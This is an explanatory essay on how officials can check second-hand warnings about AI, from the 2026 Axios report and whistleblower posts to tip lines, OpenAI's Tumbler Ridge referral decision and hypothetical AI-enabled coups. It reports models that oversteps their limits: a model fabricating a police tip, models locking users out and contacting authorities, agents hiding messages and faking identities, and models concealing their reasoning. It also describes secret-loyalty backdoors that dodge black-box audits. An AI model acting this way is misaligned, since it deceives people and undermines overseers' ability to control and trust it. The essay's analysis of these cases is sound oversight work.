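The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the posts had led three senators from opposite ends of the debate to back one bill. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency, and the House planned to sit for only four more days before the November elections.

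Members also looked for someone to explain the danger. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine Intelligencer that about six members of Congress had turned up at a meeting he had arranged with one. Thezvi quotes him as saying that they asked how much time was left and what they should do. Soares could explain why superintelligence might be dangerous, but he worked outside the companies and could not tell members what the companies' test records contained. His institute had also worked with DEY., so members could be wrong to treat his briefing as independent confirmation of Coxon's warning.

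The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the 5 October hearing after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. Coxon testified that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" and that kill switches would not be enough in the long run. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its advanced models for dangerous capabilities and was better placed than Coxon to answer questions about particular results. The council was considering bills to require outside validation of some systems before their use in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of any fines.

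### What two dozen sources can prove

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributed the Axios report of 24 November to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

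A journalist is usually a better intermediary than the engineer's friend. She can ask every source how they know, compare their answers and put the claims to the companies. But she also promises to protect her sources, so an official who reads the article can't question them. The official could ask her questions that don't require names, such as how many sources had seen test results themselves and whether they were all describing the same model. She might refuse, and demanding names would probably scare off other witnesses. It would be better to give staff a way to contact the official directly, ideally with protections like those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025.

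Two dozen sources are strong evidence that staff were arguing about whether to release these models, but poor evidence of how many staff were worried. As an invented example, suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people. A persistent reporter could find two dozen who thought the models unsafe to release whether 2 per cent of staff (200 people) or 60 per cent held that view.

The number of sources is even weaker evidence about the models. Twenty colleagues could all be repeating one team's finding, which may be wrong. Some of the people Mills spoke to about whether to train new models did not work at either company, so they may have been intermediaries themselves.

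As with the reports on Iraq, the wording grew stronger as others repeated it. Mills wrote of "many employees", and the next day Senator Brian Schatz said that the alarm was "nearly universal". He may also have had other warnings in mind, but two dozen sources are not enough to show that the alarm was nearly universal.

An official could check some of the claims more easily than others:

| Claim | What would check it |
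|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Some evidence is public: Mills cites mathematical proofs produced with unreleased models at both companies |
| Models are hard to contain in internal tests | Test logs and records of escapes |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or give false accounts of it | Repeat tests by an outside evaluator |
| Many staff think the models unsafe to release | A confidential survey of staff who have worked with them |
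| Executives will put profit before safety | Nothing in advance, though later release decisions would be evidence |

The staff survey would be the cheapest of these checks. A company's directors could commission one from an outside firm and have results in a week or two. It would replace "many" with a number without exposing anyone who had talked to Axios.

In their replies to Mills, neither company denied the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial slightly supports the report, because Amodei does contradict stories he rejects. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that a day later Amodei called a separate Axios story about his views on human free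 will "absurd". But the replies also suited the companies by making them look careful and their models powerful. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected such warnings of being advertising.

Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for that year's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official who focuses only on blocking a release could therefore miss a safety bypass that involves using the model internally.

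### The response in November and December

Senators Schatz, Mark Kelly, Chris Van Hollen and Sanders responded to the Axios report within about a day. Sanders demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Kelly asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies", a demand better suited to an unverified report because examiners could find out whether the report was true.

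Democrats had won control of Congress, starting in January. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), a 4 December Associated Press report published by CityNews, lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted a kill switch. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency. But lawmakers had not agreed which ideas to put in a final bill, whether federal law should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee.

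The main argument against new restrictions was that they would hold the industry back. President Donald Trump considered the industry vital to global competition and the American stock market, and he preferred companies to police themselves. He also rejected the warnings of catastrophe and, according to Asianet Newsable, argued that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia favoured safeguards but opposed a broad slowdown. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the co-sponsor of Lieu's kill-switch bill, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" rules that would let AI flourish.

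If these opponents are right about the harm a pause would do, the action threshold for a pause is high, and the Axios report alone may not meet it. But their argument is weak against reading test records or sending in examiners, because neither would slow an American company much relative to a Chinese one. Officials could accept everything Trump said about the race and still want to know whether the models were under control.

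### Checking a claim about an unreleased model

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate his administration's AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chairman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". One of those leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. But the force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that it was still only considering mandatory reports. The force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

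Without a firm deadline, incident reports can be slow. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, but the case became public only in October. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and says the company seems to have known many months before the public did. Even a prompt report covers only what the company noticed, so the worst incidents may be missing if a model is good at hiding its reasoning.

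At the end of September, Deutscher (2026) reported in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was drafting civil investigative demands and expected to send them to OpenAI and Anthropic in the coming weeks. These are formal requests for information about a possible violation, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. They could reveal private company records, such as test results and messages in which staff objected to a release.

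The FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers. The agency has a clear reason to ask about the 53 or more times OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites, but less reason to ask about a model that no customer has used, unless the company has made misleading claims about it. Companies also tend to negotiate over how much they must hand over, so an official could wait weeks for the first useful documents and much longer for any findings.

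The EU's AI Office can also ask developers for documents about general-purpose models, and it can evaluate the models itself. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. But the EU's powers mainly concern models on the European market, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a model it uses only internally. The company might release the model before that dispute is resolved. The Axios report would still help the office write better questions. A company can answer a general question about safety with a general assurance, but that would be harder if the office asked for every test in which a model gave a false account of its reasoning.

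Outside evaluators can produce new evidence by running the model themselves. Moody mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute published its own report after agents created fake human identities during its tests. Officials therefore did not have to rely on a company to disclose that problem. An evaluator who already has access could repeat a disputed test within days, but arranging access for a new evaluator might take weeks. The company usually decides which version of the model an evaluator can test and for how long.

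Evaluators can also have ties to the companies they check. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later hired it to review incidents involving its own agents. Deutscher reports that the FTC was expected to look into METR too. Testing is also getting harder, because a model that conceals its reasoning could pass a test it ought to fail. Catching a model deceiving its monitors would strongly support what Mills's sources said, but finding nothing would be less reassuring than it would be for an older, simpler model.

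Any member of Congress could have begun the check on 25 November by sending both companies the same short letter. The member could have asked for every containment failure in tests of unreleased models since the summer, the date the company told the government about each one, and the name of any outside evaluator who had tested the models. A single member could not have forced the companies to answer, but if one company had sent its records and the other had refused, the member would have known which to investigate first.

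## Tip lines, companies that report users, and tips written by AI

Few members of the public can reach a senator or the head of an intelligence service, so most send their warnings to a tip line, where a junior employee may have only minutes to decide whether to pass them on. AI companies now do similar work when they search users' chats for signs of planned violence. In July 2026, an AI model sent a false tip to a police website.

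### How a tip line sorts reports

At intake, an employee or a web form records what the source says and how to reach them. An employee then searches for earlier reports with the same name, address or online account, and grades the new report by how urgent and how credible she judges it to be. Finally, she refers it to an office that can check it, or closes it.

A mistaken closure is harder to correct than a mistaken referral. If a tip line employee refers a worthless report, a field office wastes an afternoon finding that out, but if she closes a serious one, nobody may look at it again until the violence happens. A tip line should therefore require more justification for closing a report of violence than for referring it, for instance by having a supervisor review each closure. The supervisor should read the transcript, because someone who hears only the employee's summary is getting a second-hand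 report and will probably repeat her error.

On 5 January 2018, a woman who knew 19-year-old Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. In a call of about 13 minutes, she described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing social media posts, and said she feared he would get into a school and start shooting. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida.

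David Bowdich, then the FBI's acting deputy director, explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that March how the warning was lost. The employee who took the call searched the files and found a September 2017 report from a man in Mississippi about a YouTube comment, in which someone using Cruz's name had written that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Agents had been unable to identify the author and had closed the case. The January caller could have told them who he was and where to find him, but the employee spoke to a supervisor and then closed the call as having no lead value.

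The tip line was receiving about 4,000 messages a day, roughly half by telephone and the rest online. That volume explains why its staff were in a hurry, but this employee had already taken the time to listen to the caller and find the earlier report. Two days after the attack, the FBI admitted that under its own rules she should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office. Nobody can know whether a visit from agents would have stopped Cruz, who had bought his rifle legally.

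Florida's commission of inquiry reported in January 2019 that at least 30 people had known of Cruz's troubling behaviour and had either not reported it or seen nothing come of their report. In November 2017 a caller told the local sheriff's office that he could be "a school shooter in the making", but the deputy who took the call did not write a report. A written report would have achieved little by itself, but the next person to search for Cruz's name would have found it.

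### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

An AI company that finds a threatening chat is an intermediary between the user and the police. Unlike the engineer's friend, it can forward the user's exact words. But the company can't see whether the user owns a gun, and its reviewers have to tell a plan from a short story or a fit of anger.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later, The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

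The best primary source for the company's decision is a letter of 26 February from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

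The letter does not describe the messages. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the messages described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and alleges that the review team recommended a referral but the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Plaintiffs also say that two reviewers saw a credible threat, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

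No court has tested these allegations. They and the letter could both be true, since reviewers could have recommended a call and managers could then have decided that the case didn't meet the threshold. The newspaper and the plaintiffs may be relying on the same few employees, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that average use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025. If so, OpenAI could not have told the police in June which building to protect, but it could have given them a name. The figures cover months after the ban, so they must include messages from the second account, which OpenAI had not yet connected to the banned user.

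More of the record should soon be public. On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats under seal. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the parties to black out only weapon-making instructions and one person's name, and set 8 December for filing the unredacted complaints. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is fighting a separate demand for documents in Canada, where it has asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

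### The meaning of "imminent"

Two months after the ban, OpenAI published its test for referring users to the police. *Helping people when they need it most* said the company might do so if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, OpenAI said the test required an imminent and credible risk of such harm.

A credible threat may not be imminent, so requiring imminence can exclude a true warning. The attack came about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who was certain in June that this user would attack someone the following February could have decided that the threat was not imminent.

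Requiring an imminent threat makes sense before sending armed officers to a house at night, but less sense before asking the police whether they already know the person. Castanet reports that police had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns. If some of those visits took place before the ban, a referral could have prompted an officer to compare them with the chats. The company had the chats and the police had the record of visits, whereas at Parkland one employee had both reports and closed the case.

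O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers now consider that a user may be planning violence without discussing the target, means and timing. The company said it would refer the June 2025 account to police if it found the account today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

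Going by O'Leary's dates, OpenAI seems to have relaxed the test after it closed this case but before the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold should review the cases it rejected under the old one. That was one of Solomon's demands when he spoke to Sam Altman in March. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that he wanted OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP.

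Solomon had already complained that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the letter's promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Karadeglija (2026) reported that by April OpenAI had also promised him an account of its new systems for finding high-risk offenders. Later that month, OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags a chat, a trained reviewer reads it in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. The test therefore still includes the word "imminent", so any real change is in how reviewers interpret it.

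### The cost of reporting more users

Much of the criticism of OpenAI in 2025 was that it told the police too much. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described users' anger on learning that the company scanned their conversations and might report them. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told Canadian reporters that excessive enforcement can itself do harm. Its example in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) was police arriving unannounced at a young person's door.

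People who expect a visit from the police may also stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to a model that runs on their own computer. The company then loses the warning and the chance to direct them to help. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

OpenAI makes few referrals compared with its hundreds of millions of users. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report, puts the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. It says some staff pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

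Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent chats each year, and that five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict test, the reviewers refer 30 accounts and catch one of the five. Under a looser test, they refer 1,000 and catch three. The extra 970 referrals find two more attackers, a rate of about 0.2%. If a referral prevents one attack in ten, and an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, then referring a user is worthwhile when the chance that they will attack is above about 0.1%, and the looser test is better. But if frightening or mishandled visits make the average needless referral five times as harmful, that threshold rises to about 0.5% and the strict test is better.

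Both conclusions depend on numbers that only the companies and the police could supply. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for referrals for planned violence. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues that governments should demand openness before they demand more reports to the police. He is right at least about the order, because if OpenAI published how many accounts its reviewers examined, how many it referred and what the police found, outsiders could judge whether its threshold was too high.

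The police could also agree to search their own records after a referral and contact the user only if they found something else of concern. Each mistaken referral would then do less harm, which would justify a lower threshold for referral. The user would still lose some privacy, because a private conversation would put their name in police files. Police and companies would need a rule for deleting the name when the search found nothing.

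### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, fast models (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025), filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named the street given on the web page, said the sighting was from the same period, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

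The tip had no original source, because nobody had seen anything. Its one specific detail, the street, came from the police's own page, so a detective who took it as confirmation would have been relying on circular reporting. On the Admiralty Code, an unsigned tip like this gets an F for reliability. Anyone who had read the page could have made the tip fit what the police already believed, so that fit is not a good reason to give it a 3 for credibility.

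The website marked the tip as spam. It never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have reviewed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police have not explained why the site treated it as spam. If the blank contact fields were the reason, the same filter could discard a true tip from a witness who is afraid to give a name.

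The department could check whether its filter rejects genuine tips by reading a random sample of the rejected ones. If staff read 300 and find no genuine tip, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of rejected tips are genuine. Even 1% may be too many if the filter rejects thousands of tips, so staff might read more of the rejected tips from cases where a witness would have reason to hide.

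Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. It published a report two days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The ten weeks may reflect how hard it is to review the records of automated tests. The last nine days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic knew by then that it had put a false statement into the records of a murder case, and it needed only to make a phone call.

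The company explained that the model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That fits this case poorly, because the model had no rule against forms to work around. The gap in the instructions better explains why it submitted the form, but not why it claimed to remember a sighting.

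Anthropic ended the testing process, added a check for future tests and said it was changing how it trains its models. It called the effects minimal, but warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models improve.

### When models report wrongdoing themselves

Researchers have separately studied models that try to expose crimes they find in a user's files, which the Philadelphia model was not trying to do. They have mostly done this by giving a model fake evidence of misconduct and tools for contacting people outside.

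Anthropic described an early example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When testers showed the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative, it "frequently" took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing the police and the press. In one test it wrote to American regulators about falsified clinical trial data. Anthropic gave no percentage for how often the model took such action.

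The software developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench. Models read the internal records of a fictional drug company that was hiding safety problems. Some versions gave the model an email tool and others a command line, and the prompt told it to act either boldly or more tamely. Browne counted how often each model contacted the government or the press, and in July 2025 he reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rate so far.

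*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a November 2025 paper by Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, used a wider range of staged misconduct. Whistleblowing rates differed greatly between model families. Telling the model to act morally raised them substantially, while a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered them. A model's rate can therefore vary widely between workplaces, and a single figure means little without the prompt that produced it.

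These experiments measure how readily a model reports misconduct but don't measure how often its reports are correct. All the misconduct was invented, so any report that reached a real authority would have been a false alarm. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would also need to count how often models report innocent conduct that looks suspicious in the records, such as a payment that seems like a bribe until the reader sees the contract.

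The distinction matters because real fraud is rare in the files that models read, so most of a model's reports could be false even if it seldom accused an innocent company. The same is true of engineers' warnings about skipped tests. A rival could also plant documents for a model to find. BGR quotes Anthropic's warning that such a model can make errors when users give it "incomplete or misleading information".

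Developers reacted angrily in 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes one who said he would never give the model access to his computer. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* raises a longer-term worry that once legislators know a model can inform the police, they will insist that it does. It adds that a model cannot reliably tell someone planning a murder from someone writing a murder mystery.

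A safer design would have the model report its suspicion to someone inside the organisation, such as a compliance officer, and attach the documents. This fails if that person is part of the fraud, so a company could name a second recipient on its audit committee. Either of them could ask for the missing contract before anyone called the police. An official who receives a report from a model should ask for the files and treat the model's summary as a second-hand account.

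### When detail is cheap to produce

Officials have long taken detail as a sign that a tip is true, because a liar had to invent the details and keep them consistent, but AI has made both much easier.

Suppose 60% of true tips are detailed and well written, and 5% of false ones used to be. Those qualities were then 12 times as common in true tips as in false ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 12. If hoaxers start using AI and 40% of false tips become detailed and well written, the ratio drops to 1.5, even though true tips haven't changed. Poor writing doesn't become a sign of honesty either, because a hoaxer can ask a model to add spelling mistakes.

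Curveball's technically sound descriptions of mobile laboratories misled analysts in the same way, but he had studied chemical engineering. A caller with no training can now get a plausible account of a skipped safety test, in the right vocabulary, from a chatbot within a minute. This weakens one of the checks on the engineer's friend, because an odd technical name that once suggested he was repeating something he had heard could now have come from a chatbot.

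The name is still useful if the regulator can check it against something that neither the caller nor a model could have read. If the laboratory's private records list a test by that name for that week, the match is strong evidence that the story began inside the company. Murder detectives use the same method when they keep some facts about a crime out of the newspapers. The Philadelphia tip would have failed this check because the police had already published the street.

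AI makes it easier for one person to pose as several sources, so ten messages in ten different styles may all come from the same person. A tip line can respond by calling people back and asking for original files, and it should ask each person how they learned of the planned misuse. These checks don't prove that someone is honest, but a hoaxer has to spend time on every call, and an honest witness may welcome one.

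### California's channel for the public

California has created a tip line specifically for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and, besides protecting some employees who report dangers, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The law covers four kinds:

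- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

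The engineer's friend could not easily use this channel on Wednesday, because a plan to skip a test on Friday is not yet an incident under any of these definitions, even if it breaks the company's own safety rules. The Philadelphia tip does not qualify either. The fourth definition comes closest to covering what Axios's sources said about models that hide their reasoning, but a developer could answer that its staff saw this behavior only in tests designed to provoke it.

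Under the law, a report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A person without training can provide the date and description, but explaining why the event qualifies may require both a lawyer and an engineer. The law doesn't require senders to say how they know about the event, which is the most useful thing to ask someone passing on another person's account. The office could add that question to its form.

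Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports, but it is allowed, not required, to review reports from the public. An employee could therefore legally leave a specific warning from an engineer's friend unread.

The state does not have to publish figures on the channel until January 2027, when the first annual summary is due. That summary has to cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so it may not show how many members of the public wrote in. The office could publish both the number of public reports it received and the number it read.

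## A report that someone plans to seize power with AI

California's incident channel does not cover warnings that someone *plans* to seize power with an AI system. No confirmed case of such a plan is publicly known, and the following example is hypothetical. A contractor is helping to install an AI system in a country's security ministry. He tells his sister that the system will secretly serve one leader, whom he names, and she calls a legislator's office. She has no technical training and has never seen the system.

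Her call rates F6 on the Admiralty Code, since nobody in the office knows her or has heard of the system before. To decide what to check, the legislator needs some idea of how such a plot could work and how plausible it is.

### How AI could take the place of accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of the danger. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate. Any of them can refuse or talk, as Butler did in 1934 and the Turkish major did in 2016. The report describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

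A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. Drones and robots could do the work of soldiers, and software could do the work of censors, officials and even workers on strike. Armies would be cautious about this, but fear of falling behind a rival could make them move too fast, and a powerful head of state could push for systems that put his orders above the law.

A leader could also use a system with a *secret loyalty*, meaning one that appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues consider the heads of AI projects the greatest risk, because they could have their AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity*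 that current models lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for someone across many settings, though they might soon acquire them. Cruder hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions was already feasible.

Finally, a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to the strongest models and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military systems. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, reduced the number of people needed to cause serious disruption. Anthropic sensibly limited access to the model, but this meant a private company was choosing who could defend themselves. Its chief executive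 also worries that with autonomous weapons there could be too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

Most of this analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack. The system in the security ministry may be far weaker, but it could still help a leader watch and censor his opponents. Davidson and colleagues think this could end in a takeover from within the government.

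### Whether a ruler could do without people

Some governments already want to automate much of their work. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal operations to AI agents within two years. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) argues that rulers who automate their governments would only come to depend on different people. Engineers have to maintain and retrain the systems, and a ruler cannot judge their work. They could delay an alert or degrade a camera feed while a rival tried to take power. A ruler who rents AI from abroad also depends on a foreign company and its government. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the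 end of the month.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI would keep a dictator safe for decades. It is less reassuring about a coup, because a plotter may need loyal systems for only a few days. The essay also assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, while Davidson and colleagues consider systems that can replace those engineers.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes a similar objection about enforcement. A ruler can use surveillance to decide whom to arrest, but police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can shirk or disobey. That will remain true until robots do much of their work. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that software can't free a ruler from uncertainty. A low threshold for flagging people leads to false accusations and a backlash, while a higher one misses real threats. The ruler would be less secure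 as a result, but that would not help the people he wrongly arrested.

According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), autonomous AI might turn against the regime that deployed it. That could ruin a coup without restoring the old government. A commenter in the online discussion of Davidson's report points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems with power, and a system with its own goals could then easily keep that power.

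*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues explain this failure by arguing that an AI project could be so far ahead of its overseers that they could not detect what it had built. The legislator can apply the same test to the ministry by asking who would notice if the leader gave the system an unlawful order, and who could stop it.

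### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and colleagues favour safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what models can do, monitoring of AI systems, and security against tampering by insiders. They also want suppliers to enforce their terms of use by technical means. Some readers objected that a human coup would be less bad than an AI takeover, and might even prevent one by ending the race between developers. The reply was that audits and monitoring reduce both dangers, though each safeguard needs its own assessment.

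Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while taking power. They hope that he could not remove all of them alone, and that most leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity.

A 2026 dispute showed how hard it can be for either a company or a government to withdraw an AI system from government use. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted it, and Anthropic sued. By several accounts, the military still relied on Claude during its strikes on Iran that March, despite a government-wide ban, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. The legislator therefore has much more room to act before the ministry's system goes into service than afterwards.

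### Fewer witnesses and harder evidence

The sister's phrase "will secretly serve one leader" could paraphrase any of several remarks by her brother. He may have said that the leader's private office holds the only administrator account, that the system openly puts the leader's requests first, or that somebody trained a hidden loyalty into it. An installer could easily see who has an account, but would be much less likely to know about hidden training unless he had worked on it or somebody had told him. If somebody told him, he is an intermediary too.

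A plot that relies on AI also needs fewer people, so fewer can report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows of a plot has an independent 5% chance of warning an official. If 100 people know, the chance of at least one warning is over 99%, and the chance of two or more is 96%. If only five people know, those chances fall to 23% and 2%. An official who waited for a second witness would miss nearly every five-person plot. The absence of a second witness is therefore only weak evidence against the sister's story, though it doesn't support her story.

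The decisive evidence may be inside the system, where only specialists can look for it, and even they may not find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes how researchers built a secret loyalty into models of three sizes and then tested them using only their outward behaviour. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model was meant to favour, but still seldom detected the loyalty. Monitoring the training data was much more reliable.

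The leader's name could therefore be the most useful thing the sister passes on, because inspectors would know what to test for. A clean result would still prove little. If a test detects 20% of hidden loyalties and raises a false alarm on 2% of systems without one, a clean result lowers a 10% suspicion only to about 8%, while a positive result raises it to about 53%. The legislator should also ask for the records of how the supplier trained the system.

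The ministry may choose the inspectors, and the leader may be able to dismiss them. Before relying on their findings, the legislator should ask who appointed them, who pays them and whether they chose which version to test. A national auditor who answers to the legislature would be more independent. The supplier's records are useful too, particularly if the supplier is abroad, where the leader has less control over it. The supplier could be part of the plot, but the legislator can still compare its records with the ministry's and ask for an explanation if, for example, the supplier lists four administrators and the ministry lists one.

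### Checking the report in parts

Nobody in the legislator's office can tell whether an AI system is secretly loyal to a politician. They can check several ordinary facts that the brother's story depends on:

| Part of the report | Quiet check | Reversible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry has a contract for the system | Search budget and procurement records for the supplier's name | Ask the ministry and supplier to preserve their records |
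| Installation is due on a certain date | Compare the brother's date with the delivery schedule | Delay the connection to live data, and keep the present staff in their jobs |
| The leader or his office controls access | Ask both the ministry and the supplier who can change the system's instructions | Require someone from another service to approve each change |
| The system lacks proper approval | Ask for the approving officer's name, the legal basis and the security tests | Hold the launch until a named officer signs for it |

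The supplier's name matters because a large ministry may have many AI contracts. Banerjee and Aarne report that the US Department of Defense had 657 in August 2023. If the legislator finds the contract and the date matches, the sister probably got those details right. But an ordinary upgrade would also have a contract and a date, so they are almost no evidence of a plot.

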